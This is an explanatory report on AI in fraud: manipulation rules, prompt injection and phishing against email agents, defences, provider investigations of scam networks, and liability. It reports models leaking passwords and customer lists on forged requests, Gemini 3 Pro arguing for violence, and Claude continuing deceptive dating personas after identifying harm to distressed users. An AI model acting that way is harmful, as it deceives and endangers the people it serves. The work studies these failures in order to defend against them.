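Including manipulation in a safety framework has not guaranteed better behaviour. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, it was the only one of the three companies with a formal category for manipulation, yet the model argued for violence and abuse far more readily than the other two companies' models.

European law applies regardless of what a company's own framework covers. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the ban applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is likely to. A manipulative technique must also impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A chatbot that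 tricked pensioners into moving their savings to an unsuitable fund could well meet these conditions, but one that manipulated a user through flattery into giving slightly more to charity almost certainly would not.

Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four risks before harm occurs: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it, so OpenAI has to assess manipulation in Europe even though it dropped that risk from its own framework. The Code lets each company define the level of risk it considers acceptable.

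## AI assistants as targets of deception

A fraudster can also deceive the model instead of the person. An assistant that reads email, searches files and sends replies has its user's access and often works while nobody is watching. The usual method is prompt injection, the hidden instructions described earlier. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes it as social engineering aimed at an AI.

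Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive the developer's system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's email as tokens in one sequence. Developers mark where each part came from, but the model has to learn to respect the markers. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents in healthcare, therefore treats prompt injection as inherent in the design of these systems rather than as a fixable bug.

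### A forged request to a clerk

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps the refunds. OpenAI recommends likewise assuming that some attempts to deceive an agent will succeed, and limiting the damage they can do.

The Decoder, a technology news site, calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with ordinary scams misleading, and the comparison is inaccurate in some respects. An office clerk can usually tell the director's voice from a letter that quotes her, but an AI assistant receives both as text. The clerk also knows how the director usually asks for things and can check with her in person. Thousands of people may use the same model, so an email that deceives one person's assistant will probably deceive many others.

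### One message in three stages

Suppose Anna asks her AI assistant to summarise the day's email. In one message, a stranger posing as a colleague asks for the latest customer list. The assistant can search Anna's files and send mail.

A filter can check the message when it arrives and hold it back. If the message gets through, good training should lead the model to tell Anna in its summary that somebody wants the customer list, instead of sending it. If the model does try to send the list, the software around it can block mail to an address Anna has never used, or ask her first.

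Ordinary refusal training may not help at any of these stages, because Anna's request is harmless and the stranger's looks harmless too. Colleagues often send each other customer lists, and this request is a problem only because of who is making it.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

Developers therefore rely on the ranking of sources described earlier, which *IH-Benchmark* (2026) calls an instruction hierarchy. They train the model on examples in which sources conflict, and it learns to follow the higher-ranked one. OpenAI reports that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the agent refuse, so training can work once it covers requests from third parties.

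However, the stranger's email to Anna doesn't openly conflict with anything. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Whether the request is legitimate depends on whether that statement is true. An assistant that ignored all such statements would also ignore real approvals.

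One test used 4,200 pairs of business emails. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant had authority to act, while the other made an ordinary request. When the user had asked only for a task such as a summary, a Llama model still replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 88%. The rates for the ordinary requests were nearly as high, at 50% and 85%. Many of these replies, such as those confirming a meeting, would have done no harm, but the training had made the model worse at staying within its task.

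Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write and revise emails to deceive an assistant built on the same model. In 150 scenarios, the unrevised emails produced an unauthorised reply 0.67% of the time. With up to 45 tries per scenario, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. The assistant typically mistook a claim in the email for permission from its own user. The best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 (63%), GPT-5.2 (89%) and Gemini 3 Pro (93%). The attacker had seen the assistant's system prompt, which a real attacker might not have.

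They also argue that better training cannot remove the problem completely. Suppose that a genuine approval and a forged one look identical to the assistant after every check it can make. It must then act with the same probability, a, in both cases, so

P(obeys the forged request) + P(ignores the genuine one) = a + (1 − a) = 1

Reducing one error increases the other by the same amount. Only more evidence, such as a verified sender or an answer from the user, can distinguish the two cases.

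### Screening incoming messages

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues ran the largest public test of screening, a two-phase contest held between December 2024 and April 2025 and described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025). The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to trick a simulated email assistant into sending an unauthorised message. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant, escape detection and make the assistant send exactly the right text to the right address.

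The organisers tested three kinds of detector. The first was a text classifier that examined only the email. The second, TaskTracker, checked the model's internal activity for signs that the email had diverted it from the user's task. The third used a language model as a judge. The organisers also tried spotlighting, which marks incoming text as data whose instructions the model should not follow.

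| Defence | Working attacks detected | Average tries before a team's first success | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60% |
| TaskTracker | 76% | 159 | 44% |
| Language model judge | 99.4% | 506 | 32% |
| All combined | 99.8% | not reported | 17% |

These numbers are from the first phase. The last column covers one task, which was to steal a figure from another email in an inbox handled by GPT-4o-mini. The bottom row of that column includes spotlighting.

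Fewer than 1% of the emails in that phase succeeded, yet one team in six eventually beat all the defences combined on this task. Retries explain much of the difference. If the judge misses 0.6% of working attacks, an attacker would need about 115 independent tries for an even chance of getting one past it. Contestants also got feedback on every attempt and faced no penalty for failing, so persisting was easier than it would be against a real company.

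The results also show why combining defences helps. The assistant tried to send a message after 19% of the emails that the detectors caught, but after only 4% of those they missed, so wording that deceived the assistant also tended to make the email easier to detect. In the second phase, which used stronger defences, nobody got past the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. The attacks had also become harder to detect, and the original text classifier would have caught only 43% of the ones that worked.

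Text classifiers do even worse when an attack resembles office mail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's classifiers on their paired emails and measured how often each gave a higher score to an email with a false claim of authority than to an ordinary one. The classifiers did so 43% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is partly because a classifier receives only the email, and the same claim may be true or false depending on what the user has authorised.

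### What newer models achieve

When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest on models that had not taken part, 58% worked on GPT-4o and 23% on GPT-5. Both models are now old, and developers report much lower success rates for later ones. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, which arrive in outside material, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%.

The security company Gray Swan ran a harder test using 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The companies may have used different attacks and safeguards, so these figures aren't a reliable basis for ranking one company's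 model above the other's.

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 scenarios where it controlled a web browser, though a sample of that size can't rule out a true success rate of about 3% for similar attacks. Results can vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

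These success rates come from tests and, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out, are not the probability of a breach in real use. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

### Phishing an OpenClaw agent

*Phishing for Lobsters* (June 2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes a test with plain phishing messages. Varonis built an email assistant on OpenClaw, a popular platform for AI agents, and filled its inbox with invented business records. It tested two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It ran each scenario once with instructions only about productivity and once with added instructions to beware of phishing and verify senders.

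| Message | Productivity instructions only | With security instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent request for login details from a supposed team leader | Sent them | Sent them |
| Casual request for a customer list | Sent it | Sent it |
| Gift-card offer linked to a fake website | Opened the site and entered made-up details | Blocked |
| Malicious app asking for access to a Google account | Blocked | Blocked |

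The assistant was good at technical checks, such as inspecting where a login request would lead, but it sent passwords to an outside address because a team leader seemed to need them. Varonis calls this agent phishing and distinguishes it from prompt injection. A defence against injection looks for instructions hidden in data, but the team leader's message was an open request, and the assistant needed to check who had sent it. Varonis acknowledges that the two overlap.

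The test shows that these failures can happen but not how often, because Varonis doesn't report the number of runs or the success rates. Varonis also concludes that agents are worse than people at judging social context, although no employees received the same emails for comparison. The company sells security products, so it has an interest in the result.

By contrast, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge the same year in which strangers failed to extract a secret file from Irarrázaval's OpenClaw assistant by email. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about 15 lines of security rules and had received 6,000 attempts by June. The programmer Simon Willison, who reported the result on his blog, found it surprising (Willison, 2026). Irarrázaval cautions that most people sent single messages instead of building a relationship.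 The assistant had also recorded in its memory that the flood of emails looked like a security exercise, so it was probably more suspicious than an office assistant would be.

The assistants' instructions may explain part of the difference. Irarrázaval's assistant was told never to reveal one named file, while Varonis's was given general advice to be careful. An experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian supports this explanation. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do a permitted task and also to send an outsider a message it was not allowed to send. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. But a flat ban suits a password file better than a customer list, which Anna sometimes has good reason to send.

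### Demonstrations and documented harm

Nobody lost real data in the Varonis test, and most of the other evidence also comes from demonstrations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) cites EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious email could make an assistant leak confidential files without the user clicking anything. Microsoft listed the flaw as a security vulnerability in its Copilot assistant, but the listing does not show that anyone used it to steal data. Fortune describes researchers manipulating OpenAI's Atlas browser soon after its release in October 2025.

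Criminals have tried to deceive AI tools. Red Hot Cyber's *AI Phishing is here! ChatGPT, click here now to avoid losing access!* (2025) reports a phishing campaign whose emails contained hidden instructions meant to confuse the AI tools that security teams use. This is not evidence that the attempt caused any losses. Losses could go unnoticed, however, because the user may never read the message that deceived the assistant or learn what the assistant sent in reply.

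### Limiting what the assistant can do

Permission limits work even when the model is completely deceived. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted material and the ability to send information out. Removing any one of these stops a stranger from using the assistant to steal data. Anna's assistant, for example, can write a summary without permission to send email.

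Varonis recommends giving the assistant less access when an outsider's message triggered the task, and blocking mail to new addresses unless a person approves it. The second rule would have stopped the assistant from sending anything without approval in the first two scenarios. But a sales office gets much of its business from new addresses, so the rule would interrupt its ordinary work all day. Even within these limits, a deceived assistant might give Anna a false summary, or forward a fraudulent request to a colleague who trusts mail from her account.

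### Asking the user first

Requiring the user to confirm an action lets an assistant keep a useful permission without using it unsupervised. For example, ChatGPT has a safeguard that detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, then either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks for approval.

OpenAI also tested a policy on when its agents should stop and ask, using tasks in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy reduced the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs with an unintended outcome, such as a leak or an unauthorised purchase, from 18.8% to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, which made far fewer mistakes without the policy, the share fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). These tests cover many kinds of mistake besides deception by a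 third party, and they do not show whether busy people would read the confirmation requests.

Asking users to confirm every action can protect them less than asking rarely, because people may well stop reading the requests if there are too many. As a hypothetical example, suppose an assistant asks 40 times a day and one request in 1,000 results from deception, so the user sees a bad request about once every 25 days. If the user reads only one request in five and recognises 80% of the bad ones they read, confirmations stop 16% of the attacks. If the assistant asks only four times a day, about the riskiest actions, the user might read nine in ten. Confirmations would then stop 72% of the attacks, provided the attacks involve actions the assistant still asks about.

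If the assistant asks Anna for approval and tells her only that Dan needs the customer list, it repeats the attacker's story. Showing her the full outside address gives her something to check. She may still approve the request, since people fall for phishing too, and she may be less careful with a request from her own assistant than with an email from a stranger.

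## Watching accounts, and defences outside the model

Anna and her assistant have to judge a message by what is in one inbox. The company that runs the model can compare requests across thousands of accounts, an email provider can check where a message came from, and a bank can see where the money is going. Defences that use this information depend much less on how convincing the text is.

### How providers find scam operations

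OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of the abuse the company finds falls in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text or building a website. The company's investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges.

An investigation can begin with a classifier's alert or a tip from another company. Investigators then look for related accounts. In cases from that report and from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the clues included shared internet connections, a randomly generated sign-up address, and an address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. None of these proves fraud, so people also read samples of the conversations and search the web for matching sites and profiles. If they find a scam, the company bans the whole group and records how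 the scammers operated in case they return.

Many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose that a persona steers the chat towards a payment in 60% of a scam operation's conversations and 40% of an honest companion app's. Each conversation with this clue multiplies the odds of a scam by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each one without it multiplies them by 2/3. If one account in 10,000 is a scam, and k of an account's n conversations contain the clue, then

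odds of a scam = (1/9,999) · 1.5ᵏ · (2/3)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

| Conversations | With the clue | Probability of a scam |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 60 | 25% |
| 200 | 120 | 99.9% |

The formula treats the conversations as independent. In practice, one set of instructions may shape them all, so certainty grows more slowly, and an unusually pushy but honest app could look guilty. The table also shows why investigators link accounts, since twenty accounts with ten conversations each look innocent separately but not when combined.

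### A network of dating apps

In April 2026 Anthropic found an operation of this kind. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although Claude ran about three quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. That is an average of at most 94 messages per person, or about seven a day, which is normal for two people getting to know each other. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio hired real people for video calls, which Claude could not make, and used another company's model to suggest written replies for those people to send.

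The studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, but a role-play app whose customers know they are talking to an AI might give the same instruction. Anthropic reports that neither the deception nor how the studio made money was visible within any conversation. Claude stayed in character in effectively every conversation Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some where users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, its reasoning identified the harm but it continued.

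Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to the studio, so it is unclear which signal worked. It banned the accounts and passed details to Apple, Google and the other AI companies involved. This is the only scam case in a report that covers seven kinds of harm between December 2025 and August 2026.

### Three operations from Cambodia

OpenAI's 2026 reports describe three scam operations that very likely ran from Cambodia. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers two of them. Date Bait posed as a dating service for Indonesian men with expensive tastes, then charged them for a series of invented tasks. False Witness posed as law firms that could recover money people had lost to scammers.

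The third appears in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026). This network probably worked in or around the city of Poipet. It ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and impersonated the police to collect invented fines. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

| Operation | Messages to victims | False identities and documents | Internal work |
|---|---|---|---|
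| Date Bait | Adverts, a flirtatious chatbot, translated demands for payment | Dating agency staff, a logo | Accounts, daily reports, translation between supervisors and workers |
| False Witness | Mostly translation, some replies in a lawyer's style | At least six law firms, bar association cards | None described |
| Poipet network | Translated and generated chats | Dating profiles, investment experts, passports, legal notices | Staff announcements, records of workers' debts and fines |

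Jack Stubbs, OpenAI's lead scams investigator, told Fox News that basic translation is the misuse he sees most (*OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*). Scammers translate a victim's message and then ask for help with the reply. A model could hardly refuse such requests without also refusing couples who do not share a language.

The internal work was often more incriminating than the messages to victims. Date Bait's workers had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount the workers hoped to take at the end. Some users asked for tax advice and stated their occupation as "scammer". A filter for fraudulent messages would have no reason to stop a tax question, but an investigator who sees that occupation will read every translation from the same account differently.

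WhatsApp's lead was useful because a messaging service can see accounts contacting strangers and receives complaints from users, while an AI company sees neither. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), the company also shared its findings on a romance-baiting network with WhatsApp's owner, Meta, which then investigated where the network came from.

### Did phishing fall?

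In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and compared the two halves of the year. Phishing fell by 8.6%, while account discovery (looking for valid accounts inside a compromised network) rose by 8.9%. In a shorter version, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic takes this as a sign that attackers are applying AI later in their attacks.

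The reported fall is correct but is weak evidence that criminals are writing less phishing with AI. Neither version gives the number of phishing accounts or makes clear whether 8.6% is a relative change or a difference in percentage points. If it is a relative fall in phishing's share of malicious accounts, the number of phishing accounts could still have grown. For example, if the total number of malicious accounts rose by half, the number used for phishing would rise by 37%.

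The sample also leaves out most of the people this question is about. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, all banned under rules on cyberattacks rather than fraud, and 80% had misused Claude Code, a programming tool. A romance scammer who only wanted translations would probably not be among them. Changes in detection may also have affected the comparison. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may partly explain another trend, a rise from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher.

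Phishing continued. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to build target lists, send phishing emails and track which ones worked.

### What company reports cannot show

The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse. A small operation that translates 50 messages a day would probably never appear among the published cases, even if there were hundreds like it.

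The reports also cannot count the operations nobody detected, although companies could estimate the number together. Suppose an AI company and a messaging company search independently for scam operations that use both their services. The total is then roughly

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each company finds and m is the number that both find. If the AI company found 40, the messaging company found 60 and 12 were on both lists, there would be about 200 operations, and the two companies together would have missed 112. Shared leads would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low, so the companies would have to compare lists before exchanging tips.

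The reports also do not establish that a ban stopped the fraud. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes large scam centres as persistent and likely to restart after a disruption. When WhatsApp banned one operation's fake investment groups, the scammers drafted messages blaming a competitor for false reports. In a biology case, Anthropic banned a service reselling access to Claude, and the operator returned within days.

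Some users carry on with a different model or without one. OpenAI's February report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an influence campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help. A scammer who is refused a translation has even more alternatives.

Estimates of losses come mainly from the scammers themselves. Their messages suggest that Date Bait was taking thousands of dollars a day, and that the Poipet network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but OpenAI could not verify the amounts. The share of the money that depended on AI is even harder to estimate. OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a key reason for Date Bait's reach.

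### Checking the sender

Phishing usually relies on a false sender, and software can check the sender without judging the text. The email standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC let a receiving server check whether a bank authorised a message that uses its domain. A fraudster can still register a similar-looking domain and pass the same checks.

*PiMRef* (2025) addresses this gap with a detector that identifies who the sender claims to be, compares the email's domain with a list of that organisation's real ones, and looks for a request to act. An email that claims to be from a bank but comes from another domain is suspicious however well it is written. On 14,672 phishing emails written by language models, the detector's recall (the share of phishing it caught) was 95.2% higher than that of existing tools, with almost no extra false alarms. On older collections of ordinary phishing, it improved precision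 by 8.8% without losing recall.

This is good evidence for checking identity when the attacker falsely uses a known name. Such checks would help less against an invitation from an unknown researcher, whose real domain may not be on any list. An email from a colleague's hijacked account would also pass, because it comes from the right domain. A new admirer on a dating app has no official domain to check.

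### Models that help people spot scams

Recipients can also ask a language model whether a message looks suspicious. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested this on 381 emails and reported the results in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, the preprint of the American experiment described earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms.

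That figure means it missed ten emails, and the results by category show that all ten were among the 53 ordinary phishing emails taken from online databases. It caught every email written by AI or by the human experts. However, 301 of the 363 emails came from the researchers' own phishing tool and may have shared features. Claude could also see the sender's address and often gave it as a reason for suspicion, so its success does not show that it can recognise a scam from the prose alone.

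The absence of false alarms is much less certain, because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18%, or nine false warnings a day for somebody who gets 50 legitimate emails. GPT-4o did far worse than Claude in the same test. In a smaller trial, Mistral's model wrongly flagged many legitimate emails when asked directly whether they were suspicious. All these models are now old.

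Many people already use chatbots to check for scams. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as for running them. For every operation in its October 2025 report, it also found that the model had helped people identify the scam correctly. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* estimates that people send about 15 million messages a month to check for scams.

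The ratio depends heavily on how much scamming OpenAI fails to detect. If it compares messages, scammers send ChatGPT at least 5 million a month. The dating network that Anthropic found used Claude at about that rate by itself. One undetected operation of the same size on ChatGPT would cut the ratio from 3 to 1.5. The ratio also doesn't compare benefit with harm, since one scam text can go to thousands of people, while a check usually protects one.

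Older people may also get less of the benefit. In a survey of 1,034 American adults cited by OpenAI, 78% of older respondents worried about scams but only 16% had used AI to help spot them, compared with 36% of all adults. Reaching them may require warnings inside the email and banking services they already use. OpenAI and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance have launched Scam.org, which offers support in more than 50 languages and lets people report details of scams. Fox News reports that the alliance can pass these details to companies and possibly to the police.

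### Less public data and more realistic training

In their German experiment, Czybik and colleagues personalised emails using public information linked to email addresses. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, therefore recommends making personal information harder to link in public. A university could replace staff email addresses on its website with a contact form. Heiding and colleagues suggest that people start by removing details that are useful to an attacker but not to themselves.

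Neither team measured the effect of removing data, but the German click rates give a rough upper limit. Personalisation by models almost doubled clicks among staff with public profiles, so removing all their public data might at best have halved those clicks. Academics also need strangers to be able to find them.

BIFOLD also recommends training people with personalised attacks, so that they learn not to trust a message just because it mentions their work. Heiding and colleagues propose profiling each person and teaching them about the attacks they are most likely to fall for. Neither team tested its proposal. The German click rates came from staff who had already received ordinary training, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so we cannot tell how much that training helped. An employer could test personalised training by randomly assigning staff to generic or personalised exercises,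 then sending everyone a new test email some months later.

### Limiting the damage

Good training would still leave most organisations exposed. If each of 50 employees has an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click is 99.5% by the retry formula. Training that halves the individual rate lowers this only to 92%, and even at an individual rate of 1% it is 39%.

BIFOLD's remaining recommendation is to assume that phishing will compromise some accounts and to contain the damage. An employer can restrict each account to the files its owner needs and require two people to approve a change to a supplier's bank details. These measures help whether a person or a model wrote the email, and even when the victim has done the usual checks. The Russian group in Anthropic's report often got in by abusing genuine sign-in processes, so looking for a fake login page would not always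 have revealed the attack.

A payment delay gives the victim, the family or the bank time to notice a scam. The retired doctor in Heiding and Lermen's study kept his money because his bank stopped the transfer, though one case does not show how often this works.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends largely on which payments the bank holds. Suppose that one in 1,000 first payments to a new recipient is fraudulent, the average loss is $5,000, and a day's delay saves one victim in five. Each delayed payment then prevents an average loss of

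0.001 × 0.2 × $5,000 = $1

Many customers would pay a dollar to avoid waiting a day. If the bank delays only unusual payments, and one in 50 of those is fraudulent, the average saving per delayed payment rises to $20. A one-day delay may be too short in romance-baiting, where the victim has trusted the scammer for weeks, unless bank staff also call and ask about the payment. False Witness told victims to pay in cryptocurrency, which a bank can delay only when the customer buys it.

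### Legal duties for providers

Much of the cooperation between companies is voluntary for now. According to Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna*, 11 companies signed an accord against scams in March 2026, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the dating company Match Group. Anthropic was not on the list. The *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* describes consumer safety as a shared responsibility. ABA Banking Journal's *Tech industry giants sign voluntary agreement to fight scams, fraud* (2026) reports a pledge to enforce anti-scam policies in a "timely manner", but that wording is too vague to hold anyone to.

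The economic case for making providers legally liable is that they pay for monitoring while other people get most of the benefit. Suppose monitoring costs a provider $2 million a year and prevents $10 million in fraud. Without liability, the provider gains little except a better reputation. If it had to cover 30% of victims' losses, monitoring would save it $3 million, more than the monitoring costs. Britain applied similar reasoning in October 2024, when it began requiring banks and other payment firms to reimburse most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000.

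An AI provider's responsibility for a scam is harder to establish than a bank's. The bank moves the stolen money, whereas the model may only have translated a few messages that the scammer could have translated elsewhere. A court would have to decide how much of the loss those translations caused, and nobody has good evidence for deciding that.

A narrower duty would avoid this problem. The law could require providers to investigate credible leads, preserve evidence and warn other affected companies, with penalties that don't depend on how much anyone lost. It could also require them to publish how many scam accounts they ban and how many operators return, so that public evidence depends less on cases the companies select.

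Even this duty would reduce privacy, because providers would have to keep honest users' messages for weeks, as they would for filters that read whole conversations. Some services promise not to keep any data, which protects confidential work but also hides abuse. In Anthropic's biology case, the reseller used such a service to hide what its customers were asking.

Reporting users to the police also risks getting trafficking victims prosecuted, though it might lead to their rescue instead. OpenAI warns that people who run scams can themselves be victims of trafficking, and some conversations in the Poipet network referred to apparent detention and escape attempts.

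Cost is another objection. Investigators need to understand several languages and know how criminal groups work, and a large company can afford such a team more easily than a start-up. Exempting small providers would keep their costs down, but scammers could then switch to those providers.

Strict duties on hosted models could also push scammers towards open-weight models, leaving investigators with fewer leads. How many would switch depends on the task. The dating studio already had a smaller model for suggesting replies, yet it went through resellers to get Claude for its automated personas. It apparently thought the stronger model was worth the trouble. Scammers who mainly need translation could switch much more easily.
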